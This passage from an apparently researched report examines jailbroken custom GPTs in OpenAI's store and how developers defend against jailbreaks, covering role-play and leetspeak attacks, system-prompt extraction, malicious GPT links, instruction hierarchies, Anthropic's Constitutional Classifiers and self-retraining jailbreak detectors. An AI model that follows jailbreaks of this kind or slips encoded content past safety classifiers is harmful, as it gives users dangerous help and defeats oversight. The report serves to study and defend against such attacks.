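The 2,051 GPTs came from 1,634 builders, 92% of whom made only one. The most prolific builder made 97 in four hours on 11 January 2024, the day after the store opened. All 97 were meant to get past AI detectors.

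### How many relied on instructions alone

As far as anyone knows, GODMODE GPT needed only its builder's instructions. Shen and colleagues wanted to know how many misused GPTs worked the same way, but the store hid the instructions from everyone except the builder, so they looked at behaviour instead. They took the 1,314 misused GPTs that had conversation starters, sent each one its own starters, and recorded whether it used tools such as web search or an outside service.

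They report that 79.91% of the GPTs they tested worked without tools. This figure seems to include any GPT that had at least one conversation without tools, because the shares for the four patterns they describe add up to 110%. Excluding every GPT that ever used a tool leaves between 916 and 941, or about 70%, that relied on instructions alone.

That does not mean 70% of them were jailbroken, because a builder's instructions may only point ChatGPT at a subject, and the model may give answers it would have given anyway. Another language model judged that the GPTs, without tools, answered 84% of the questions in the malware group, 77% in the illegal activity group and 46% in the hate speech group. Showing that the instructions made the difference would have required asking ordinary ChatGPT the same questions.

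In one such comparison, a GPT in the illegal activity group invited users to ask how to cross a border without permission. It answered the question, while ordinary GPT-4o did not give the same help. The researchers got the GPT to reveal its instructions, which contained a widely known role-playing jailbreak. At least one GPT in the store therefore had the same basic design as GODMODE GPT, with a jailbreak in the system prompt and no tools, but it is unknown how many others did.

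Builders could also get prohibited content from outside services instead of OpenAI's model. One GPT connected to a Japanese adult video service and displayed its material inside ChatGPT. In the illegal activity group, GPTs that called an outside service answered every question, compared with 77% for those without tools. However, only 49 of the 4,579 test conversations used an outside service and no built-in tool, which is weak evidence that such connections work better. Some connections also failed because the outside service did not respond.

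### Vortex GPT

On 31 May 2024, two days after Pliny announced GODMODE GPT, a builder whom Shen and colleagues call U173 created "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]". It disappeared between GPTracker's rounds of 17 July and 31 July, 47 to 61 days after its creation. On 3 August, the same builder created another GPT, this time without "[JAILBROKEN]" in the name, called "Vortex GPT".

The builder may have thought the word had attracted OpenAI's attention. Shen and colleagues also counted the new version, without the word, as misused. They judged GPTs only by name, description and conversation starters, so one of these must still have revealed the GPT's purpose.

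Shen and colleagues do not report how many people used Vortex GPT, whether its jailbreak worked, or what happened to the second version. They treat the first version's disappearance as a removal by OpenAI, but OpenAI may not have removed it, since builders can also delete a GPT or make it private, and often do. Ogundoyin and colleagues randomly sampled 16,717 GPTs from a collection made by March 2024 and later found that 1,813 (11%) were inaccessible. Still, a takedown is the better explanation, because a builder who had lost interest would be unlikely to make a near-identical replacement so soon.

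Vortex GPT lasted for weeks with "JAILBROKEN" in its name, while GODMODE GPT lasted for hours. OpenAI may well have acted quickly on GODMODE GPT because of the publicity, but with only one GPT of each kind to compare, other explanations also fit. Pliny was already known to people at AI companies. A user might have reported GODMODE GPT and not Vortex GPT. GODMODE GPT's answers about drugs and weapons may have worried OpenAI more than anything Vortex GPT produced. Or an automated check may have caught GODMODE GPT and missed Vortex GPT by chance.

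GPTracker's collection schedule also makes slow removals look more typical than they may have been. It checked the store every 14 days, so a GPT online for *t* days, where *t* is less than 14, had about a *t*/14 chance of being online during a check. That chance is less than 2% for a GPT that lasted six hours, while one that lasted two weeks or more was certain to be online for at least one check. OpenAI could have removed hundreds of jailbroken GPTs within hours, without publicity, and hardly any would be in the data.

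To find out whether publicity speeds up removal, a researcher would need to know when each of a large set of similar GPTs appeared and disappeared, and how much attention it got in between. They would also have to separate the effect of attention from the effects of its causes, since a GPT that works unusually well may attract both more posts on X and more complaints. OpenAI has most of these records but has not published them.

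### What happened when researchers reported them

On 11 September 2024, Shen and colleagues sent OpenAI a list of 1,804 misused GPTs. Two weeks later, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone. Removals had been fairly steady until then, and this was the largest jump in the period, so the list almost certainly caused most of the increase.

This is better evidence about how OpenAI enforced its rules than the contrast between Vortex GPT and GODMODE GPT, because it covers many GPTs and the date of the report is known. Many of the GPTs had been in the store for months, and OpenAI was evidently willing to remove most of them once someone pointed them out. This suggests that OpenAI's own checks had missed them or given them a low priority. Publicity could also speed up a removal by bringing a GPT to OpenAI's attention.

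The other 488 GPTs were still up on 25 September, and more disappeared in the following weeks. OpenAI may have been working through the list, or may have disagreed with some of the researchers' judgements. The researchers reported another 247 GPTs on 12 November and were still waiting for OpenAI's response when they submitted their paper two days later.

The researchers found five builders out of 1,634, including the one behind Vortex GPT, who made a new misused GPT after losing an earlier one. That is very few, but most of the builders had lost nothing until September and had only a few weeks to make a replacement before the search ended. The researchers also counted each OpenAI account as a different builder, so they would have missed anyone who came back under a new account.

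### GPTs that the search would miss

GPTracker would probably not have found GODMODE GPT. If Pliny shared it only by link, the store's search could not have returned it. If Pliny listed it in the store, it appeared and disappeared between the rounds of 22 May and 5 June. Even if a round had taken place while it was listed, GPT-4o mini would have had to recognise it from its public details. Pliny called it a jailbreak on X, but the wording of any store listing is unknown.

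A builder could also avoid detection by giving a jailbroken GPT a dull name and an innocent description. Shen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI could find these GPTs by asking them a set of prohibited questions and comparing their answers with the ordinary model's. If ordinary ChatGPT answered two out of 100 questions and a GPT called "Homework Helper" answered 60, the builder's instructions would almost certainly be undermining the model's refusals.

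Outside researchers could not do this for the whole store. ChatGPT limited each paying account to 40 prompts every three hours, and at that rate one account would need more than six years to send one prompt to each of the 755,297 GPTs. OpenAI is not bound by this limit. It can also read the builders' instructions and search them for known jailbreaks, which would have caught the GPT with the role-playing prompt.

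### Attacks on builders and on users

Research on the security of custom GPTs deals with three different threats:

- A builder helps willing users to break the rules. In the bakery example, this is the customer who saves a jailbreak in a GPT and shares the link.
- A user attacks a builder's GPT. The bakery publishes an honest GPT with baking advice, and a customer tricks it into revealing the secret recipe.
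- A builder deceives users. Someone publishes a GPT called "Bread Coach" that sends people to a fake payment page.

Pliny built GODMODE GPT to help willing users. Pliny plainly stated the GPT's purpose when announcing it, and people opened it for that reason.

Ogundoyin and colleagues studied how users can attack a builder's GPT. Their automated tool sent prepared prompts for seven kinds of attack to the 14,904 GPTs in their sample that were still accessible. Role-playing prompts worked on 96.51% of the GPTs. More than 92% revealed their system prompts, 91.22% produced phishing content, and 31.36% were vulnerable to all seven kinds of attack.

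These numbers are far higher than the 0.27% that Shen and colleagues found, but they measure vulnerability to attacks such as role-playing prompts, and the builder of a vulnerable GPT may have done nothing wrong. The most popular GPTs were not reliably safer. Between 0.63% and 99.25% of them were vulnerable, depending on the attack, so the type of attack mattered far more than the GPT's popularity.

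Much of this weakness probably came from OpenAI's models. Ogundoyin and colleagues tried the same prompts on eight of them, including GPT-4o, and found them generally more secure than custom GPTs but still vulnerable to role play, reverse psychology and requests for malicious code. A builder's instructions for, say, a recipe assistant do not remove these weaknesses and may accidentally make them worse.

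If a role-playing prompt could jailbreak nearly every GPT in the store, an already jailbroken GPT would mainly have saved users the step of pasting in a prompt, rather than given them a new ability. This depends on what counted as a successful jailbreak, however, since a chatbot can play a character without providing anything dangerous.

Zejun Zhang and colleagues, whose work Shen and colleagues cite, found that many GPTs' system prompts were easy to extract and that builders often copied one another's GPTs. Jailbroken GPTs can be copied in the same way, so copies could outlast the original.

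*GPT in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) is about deceptive builders, and Shen and colleagues measured one form of the problem. They collected the web addresses in the public details of all the GPTs and checked them with VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of more than 90 security companies. They counted an address as malicious if at least four companies had flagged it as such. They found 50 malicious addresses, which appeared on 446 GPTs. Security companies had labelled 33 as phishing sites and 28 as sources of malware, with some overlap.

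One builder made 21 GPTs aimed at people interested in subjects such as quantum computing and cryptocurrency. Their listings pointed to a website that VirusTotal rated as harmless, but the site redirected visitors to a suspected phishing page. Another builder made 80 GPTs with ordinary names, including a coding assistant and a logo designer, and each linked to a suspected malware site. People had 139,435 conversations with these 80 GPTs, but it is unknown how many people clicked the link. The search of names, descriptions and conversation starters had also picked out several of the first builder's GPTs. The ordinary names of the second builder's GPTs would have made them harder to find that way.

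A custom GPT can also pass parts of a conversation to an outside service, and OpenAI warns that it does not audit or control how such services use or store the data. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,286 GPTs and the 44,102 data fields that they used in calls to outside services.

A single GPT can combine these threats. A builder could advertise a jailbroken GPT, connect it to their own service and collect users' questions about illegal drugs. The victims would have good reason not to complain. Nothing in the reports suggests that Pliny did this.

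### Sharing and review in late 2026

OpenAI had started restricting who could create custom GPTs before it announced their retirement. On 18 August, a post on its forum, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), quoted a help page as stating that personal accounts could no longer create or publish them. The retirement was public by 19 September, when Koumpouras (2026), in *Το ChatGPT τελειώνει ένα από τα καλύτερα χαρακτηριστικά*, reported that OpenAI would replace custom GPTs with plugins. On 26 October, affected Enterprise customers also lost the ability to create new custom GPTs.

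In early December, days before the standard retirement date, people can still use existing GPTs. OpenAI says users can reach one by browsing the store, opening a direct link, or going through a workspace (the shared account of a company or school). Nobody could now publish a new GODMODE GPT from a personal account, but someone who already has a public GPT can still rewrite its instructions if their plan allows editing.

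The current rules address whether OpenAI checks GPTs shared only by link a little more clearly than the January 2024 announcement did. According to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, a GPT "may be checked automatically" before the builder shares it more broadly or publishes it in the store. This seems to include sharing by public link, although "may" doesn't specify how often the checks take place.

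If OpenAI blocks a GPT from being shared, the builder can change it and try again, appeal, or keep using it privately. According to OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*, a builder who appeals cannot edit or share the GPT until OpenAI decides or the builder withdraws the appeal.

A builder might try to get round the checks by publishing a harmless GPT and adding a jailbreak later, but one case suggests that OpenAI also checks edits. In *False-flag of GPT and unfair removal of GPT from GPT store*, a builder describes how OpenAI flagged a currency-market GPT for hate or violence when the builder went to modify it. OpenAI reinstated it a few days later, after the builder contacted support. The case also shows that automated checks can wrongly flag honest builders' GPTs, though a single complaint can't show how often this happens.

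OpenAI can also act on GPTs that are already public. Users can report them through a web form, and employees may review the reports. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists possible penalties, including restricting access to a GPT, removing it from the store, and limiting or closing the builder's account. Organisations can also block all GPTs from outside builders or allow only those they have approved, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*.

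Plugins, the replacement for custom GPTs, can also contain a builder's instructions, which OpenAI calls skills. The written rules for reviewing public plugins are stricter. OpenAI's *Submit plugins* requires developers to verify their identity and provide at least eight test cases, including three that show requests the plugin should not carry out. OpenAI scans the skills for policy violations, security risks and instructions that may conflict with safe behaviour. It then reviews the plugin, which the developer can publish only after approval. To change the skills later, the developer must submit a new version.

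This review process should catch a plugin openly labeled as a jailbreak, but it might miss a carefully disguised one. The plugin directory seems to have no equivalent of GPTracker, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how well the review works.

The sharing rules also make it harder to distribute something like GODMODE GPT. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* says new workspace plugins start out private, and their owners can then share them with invited people, with anyone in the workspace who has the link, or through the workspace's directory. None of these options provides a public link that any ChatGPT user can open, so a builder who wants to reach strangers through OpenAI's own system has to go through the public directory and its review.

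A plugin can also be a file, which administrators and members with permission can upload to their workspace. A jailbreaker could post such a file online, and OpenAI could not delete the copies people had saved, as with saved copies of the launch-day prompt. But using the file would take more than opening a link, because someone with permission would have to upload it to each workspace.

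## Later models and safeguards against encoded text

Reviewing custom GPTs and plugins can keep a jailbreak out of a public directory, but it doesn't stop a prompt that people paste into an ordinary chat. For that, a developer has to change the model or the software around it. OpenAI was already working on one such change when it launched GPT-4o.

### Ranking instructions by source

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (April 2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues argued that OpenAI's models were easy to attack partly because they often gave a stranger's text the same weight as the developer's instructions. They compared this to a computer that gives every program full control. Their remedy was to train the model to rank instructions by source, with the system message first, then the user's message, then text from websites and other tools.

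When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. Suppose the bakery's system message tells its chatbot to help people choose bread. If a customer asks for answers in Spanish, the chatbot should comply, because the two instructions are compatible. If a customer tells the chatbot that it is now a gardening assistant, it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue.

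The researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo this ranking with two kinds of artificial examples. When instructions were compatible, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different levels and trained the model to give the same response it would give to the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

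They then compared the model with a version that had similar training but none of these examples. The model trained on the examples was 63% better at keeping its system prompt secret. It was also over 30% better at resisting jailbreaks, although the researchers had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training. But it refused more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

According to Willison, GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, was the first OpenAI model to use the technique. He also recorded an early failure. The system prompt told the model to translate English into French, but a message from Pliny got it to write a haiku in English instead. The training was meant to settle this kind of conflict between instructions.

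The ranking alone might not have done much to stop the launch-day prompt. The prompt was in the user's message, which ranks below the system message, but rank matters only when the two conflict. Wallace and colleagues point out that jailbreaks often don't contradict any earlier instruction. They work against the model's refusal training, which is not a message in the conversation. The hierarchy would have applied only if OpenAI had also put the relevant prohibition in ChatGPT's system prompt.

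GODMODE GPT is a harder case because Pliny's instructions were part of the system prompt. The 2024 scheme ranked the system message highest, on the assumption that whoever built the application could be trusted to write it. A model that followed this ranking perfectly would have given Pliny's instructions priority over anything the user typed.

The training might still have helped, for a different reason. Wallace and colleagues put the jailbreaks they tested in the system message, where a builder's instructions also go, so ranking can't explain why the model refused more often. It may have learned to refuse when text resembles an attack, wherever that text appears, which would also explain the extra refusals of harmless requests. If so, the same training could have weakened both of Pliny's jailbreaks, but the size of the effect can't be judged from results on GPT-3.5.

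### OpenAI's current rules for builders

OpenAI has since placed its own rules above those of developers, including people who build custom GPTs. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, sets out this order.

| Level | Source of the instructions | Can a builder override them? |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's published rules and detailed policies | No |
| System | OpenAI's rules and system messages | No |
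| Developer | Builders, companies using the API, and some OpenAI defaults | Yes |
| User | The person chatting, and some OpenAI defaults | Yes |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults on matters such as style | Yes, even by implication |

Root rules mostly prohibit behaviour that could contribute to a catastrophe, cause direct physical harm or break the law. If a builder's instruction conflicts with a root or system rule, the model should ignore that instruction and follow the others, or refuse if it cannot proceed.

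Under these rules, a model running GODMODE GPT should ignore any instruction to answer prohibited questions. It could still follow an instruction to write in leetspeak, which affects only the style of the reply. The correct response to a question about making napalm would be a refusal in leetspeak.

These levels come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026, and the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* does not mention the ranking.

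The rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the company acknowledged in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models did not yet fully follow the document. It explained that training can't cover every situation, and that a model may behave well in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in an unfamiliar situation. Mismatched generalization is one form of this problem.

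To measure the gap, OpenAI built a test with 596 prompts on 225 points in the document, including the rule about conflicting instructions. The test averages fewer than three prompts per point, so although it can reveal common failures, it can't show how well a rule holds up against someone who tries hundreds of wordings.

Outside OpenAI, training methods have lagged behind the rules. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that no earlier published method had trained a model on more than three or four levels, and it proposes a method for five. OpenAI may have better unpublished methods.

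A ranking also helps only if the model recognises that a rule applies, including when a prohibited request is written in leetspeak. As written, the current rules would stop both the launch-day prompt and GODMODE GPT, but whether they do in practice depends on how well the model's refusals extend to altered spelling.

### Why a safeguard has to read what the model reads

A classifier outside the model can have the same difficulty with disguised text. Wei and colleagues argued in a 2023 paper that a safeguard may need to be as sophisticated as the model it protects, a condition they called safety-capability parity.

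The researchers gave Base64 as an example. A model that has learned Base64 can read a question and reply in it, but a simpler filter that can't decode it won't detect anything to block in either message. As models learn more ways of writing, a filter that doesn't improve with them will miss more. Human reviewers can have the same trouble, and the researchers expected that future models might be able to hide messages in text that looks innocent.

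Leetspeak should be one of the easier disguises for a classifier to handle, but the small models in Maddula's tests misread more than a third of the leetspeak requests. A classifier based on one of these models would probably miss some leetspeak unless its developer trained it on altered spelling.

Wei and colleagues also doubted that developers could solve the problem by training a model against one known attack after another. Claude v1.3 refused every role-playing attack they tried, and even refused a harmless question inside a role-playing prompt. They inferred that Anthropic had trained it specifically against role play. The model was still vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

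### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic responded by training classifiers on disguised text. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons permitted explaining the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones.

A language model then wrote example questions and answers for each category. The researchers altered these examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once, while keeping the meaning the same. This trained the classifiers to flag the same prohibited content in many forms. The classifiers generally performed better when the researchers used more kinds of alteration.

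One classifier checked the user's message. The researchers also trained it to block attempts to set up a code with the model, or to disguise the reply so that nobody could understand it without seeing the question. A second classifier checked the reply as the model wrote it, updating its estimate of harm after every token, and cut off the reply if the estimate got too high.

For the first test, the researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a successful report. About 183 actively participated, spending more than an estimated 3,000 hours in total. They tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports achieved this, even though an answer needed only half the detail that a model without safeguards would give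 to count as a success. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product.

Sharma and colleagues mention that a "God-Mode" jailbreak by Pliny was not among the successful attacks. They date it to 2025, so it is unlikely to be GODMODE GPT. They also don't report how many people tried it, and an attack that few people tried could easily be missing from the successes.

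The second test used a more practical version, in which classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku protected the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers generated attacks by combining known jailbreaks with ciphers, translations and other changes to the text. They kept only those that worked on a model that had not been trained to refuse. They also set aside 5,681 attacks that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. A language model converted any encoded replies into plain English before marking them, so that it would not miss harmful answers written in code.

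Claude blocked 14% of the unfamiliar attacks on its own and 95% with the classifiers. No single technique got answers to all ten questions in this test either. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

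The 95% figure combines ciphers with many other techniques, so it doesn't show how well the classifiers handled leetspeak. But a smaller model successfully guarded a larger one, which suggests that a safeguard need not be as capable as the model it protects. The results still fit a weaker form of the parity argument, since the researchers trained classifiers of five sizes and found that larger ones were consistently more robust.

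Classifiers like these could in principle have stopped both of Pliny's jailbreaks, because a classifier that checks the reply can block it whether the jailbreak came from the user or from the builder of a custom GPT. However, Anthropic designed these classifiers to block content about weapons that could kill large numbers of people, which doesn't cover explicit lyrics, an attempted diagnosis or instructions for hotwiring a car. OpenAI would have needed separate rules for such topics and probably would have had to accept more wrongful refusals, since a question about bypassing a car's ignition could come from a thief or from an owner who has lost the key.

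### The 2026 version

Anthropic's researchers later found ways past their own system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some harmful replies looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the question. Leetspeak is a simpler problem, because "br34d" means the same thing whatever the question was.

The attacks that got through could make the model much less capable, an effect known as the jailbreak tax. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with another. The researchers were not reassured, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce performance less.

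The researchers' main change was to have one classifier read the reply together with the conversation that led to it. That made the system more expensive, so they looked for ways to run the full classifier less often. The table compares four versions. A "serious flaw" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Cost covers only the classifiers, with the older design set at 100.

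| System | Cost | Serious flaws found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for messages and replies | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a stronger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe in the last system is a simple calculation on the model's activations, the numbers it produces internally as it processes text. For each token, the probe works out

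probability of harm = *σ*(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are values learned in training, and *σ* converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The system averages scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't end a conversation. If the average is high enough, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's slightly more weight. Only about 5.5% of traffic needed this second check.

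Cunningham and colleagues adopted probes mainly because the model has already done most of the computation. Probes also directly address Wei and colleagues' concern about parity, because a probe can use what the protected model has already worked out, while a separate classifier has to decode leetspeak itself. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, and the two together did better than either alone.

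People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. The comparison with the older design is less certain than it may look in the table, because serious flaws were rare. If the two systems were equally strong, chance alone would produce one flaw or none in 198,000 attempts about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments between some tests.

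Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the system with two classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A safeguard can therefore stop almost anyone typing into a chat window and still fail against a well-equipped team. Pliny's two jailbreaks, by contrast, were made for ordinary ChatGPT users.

OpenAI has also adopted classifiers that work in two steps. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about biology, and a second one that uses more compute runs only if it is. These classifiers would not have affected GODMODE GPT's answers about cars or malware.

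### Detectors that keep learning

Even a good classifier can become outdated as people invent new jailbreaks. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly this happens, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from a jailbreak-sharing website, and the researchers used its visitors' votes to estimate which prompts were popular each day.

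A small language model was trained to recognise jailbreaks using the first month of data and then left unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

They then tried retraining it every week without any new human labels:

1. The current detector labels the week's messages as jailbreaks or harmless.
2. The researchers add those messages and labels to the training data.
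3. They train a new detector on all the data and use it for the following week.

When the detector was set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless messages, retraining it on its own labels reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining it on human labels gave the same result. This is surprising because a detector trained on its own labels could learn to repeat its own mistakes. The method worked here because jailbreaks changed slowly, so each week's detector could still recognise most of the next week's jailbreaks. It performed noticeably worse when it started with only one week of human-labelled data.

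Because most messages are harmless, even a false alarm rate of 0.1% can make many of a detector's warnings wrong. If one message in a thousand were a jailbreak, a million messages would include 1,000 jailbreaks. The detector would catch about 997 of them and also flag about 999 harmless messages, so about half of its warnings would be wrong.

The detector also did badly on unfamiliar kinds of attack. The researchers tried two automated methods that generate jailbreaks very different from the ones people write. Among the prompts that got harmful answers, the detector caught 10% from one method and 14% from the other.

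Piet and colleagues built a second tool for unfamiliar attacks, which tests what a prompt does instead of how it reads. When a reply seems harmful, the tool separates the reusable part of the user's message from the specific request, combines it with ten other prohibited requests, and sends them to a test model. If the replies contain at least five different kinds of harm, the tool reports a jailbreak. It caught 51% and 79% of the successful prompts from the two automated methods. It missed 4.1% of the 2023 jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages.

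The launch-day prompt was the kind of attack these tools look for, a reusable text that many people could combine with their own questions. A detector might have recognised it immediately if it resembled earlier jailbreaks. If it did not, weekly retraining would have been too slow to help on the day Pliny posted it. The second tool could have reacted sooner, but it relied on OpenAI's moderation service to identify harmful replies, so its success would have depended on how well that service handled leetspeak.

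Neither tool, as designed, would have been much use against GODMODE GPT. Both start from the user's message, which could have been an ordinary question, while the jailbreak was in the builder's instructions. OpenAI could fix this by also running the detector on those instructions. It would need to do so only when a builder saved them, which would take much less computation than checking every message.

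### Withdrawn models and downloaded models

A developer can also stop offering a vulnerable model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after complaints. Some users had become attached to its agreeable style. When OpenAI withdrew the model again on 13 February 2026, it cited low use and improvements in newer models, and did not mention jailbreaks.

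When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it automatically moved custom GPTs that used the model to the closest equivalent among its GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 models. A builder's instructions could end up running on a model the builder had never tested. An unchanged jailbreak written for GPT-4o might have stopped working after the move, or it might have kept working. GPT-4o remained available through the API at that point, so other companies' software could still use it.

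OpenAI has much less control over models that people can download. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, two open-weight language models, and the technology site Decrypt reported that Pliny had jailbroken them using a pattern similar to the earlier ones.

OpenAI could not take down gpt-oss as it did GODMODE GPT, because other people have copies of the weights on their own computers. Those copies would keep working if OpenAI deleted its own, and a corrected version would protect only those who installed it.

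Most of the safeguards described here also depend on who runs the model. Someone who runs gpt-oss at home writes the system message, can leave out any separate classifier, and sends OpenAI no messages that could be used to train a detector. The refusal training is still in the weights, but the user can weaken it with further training. A company that offers gpt-oss as an online service can add its own classifiers, but these protect only that service's users.
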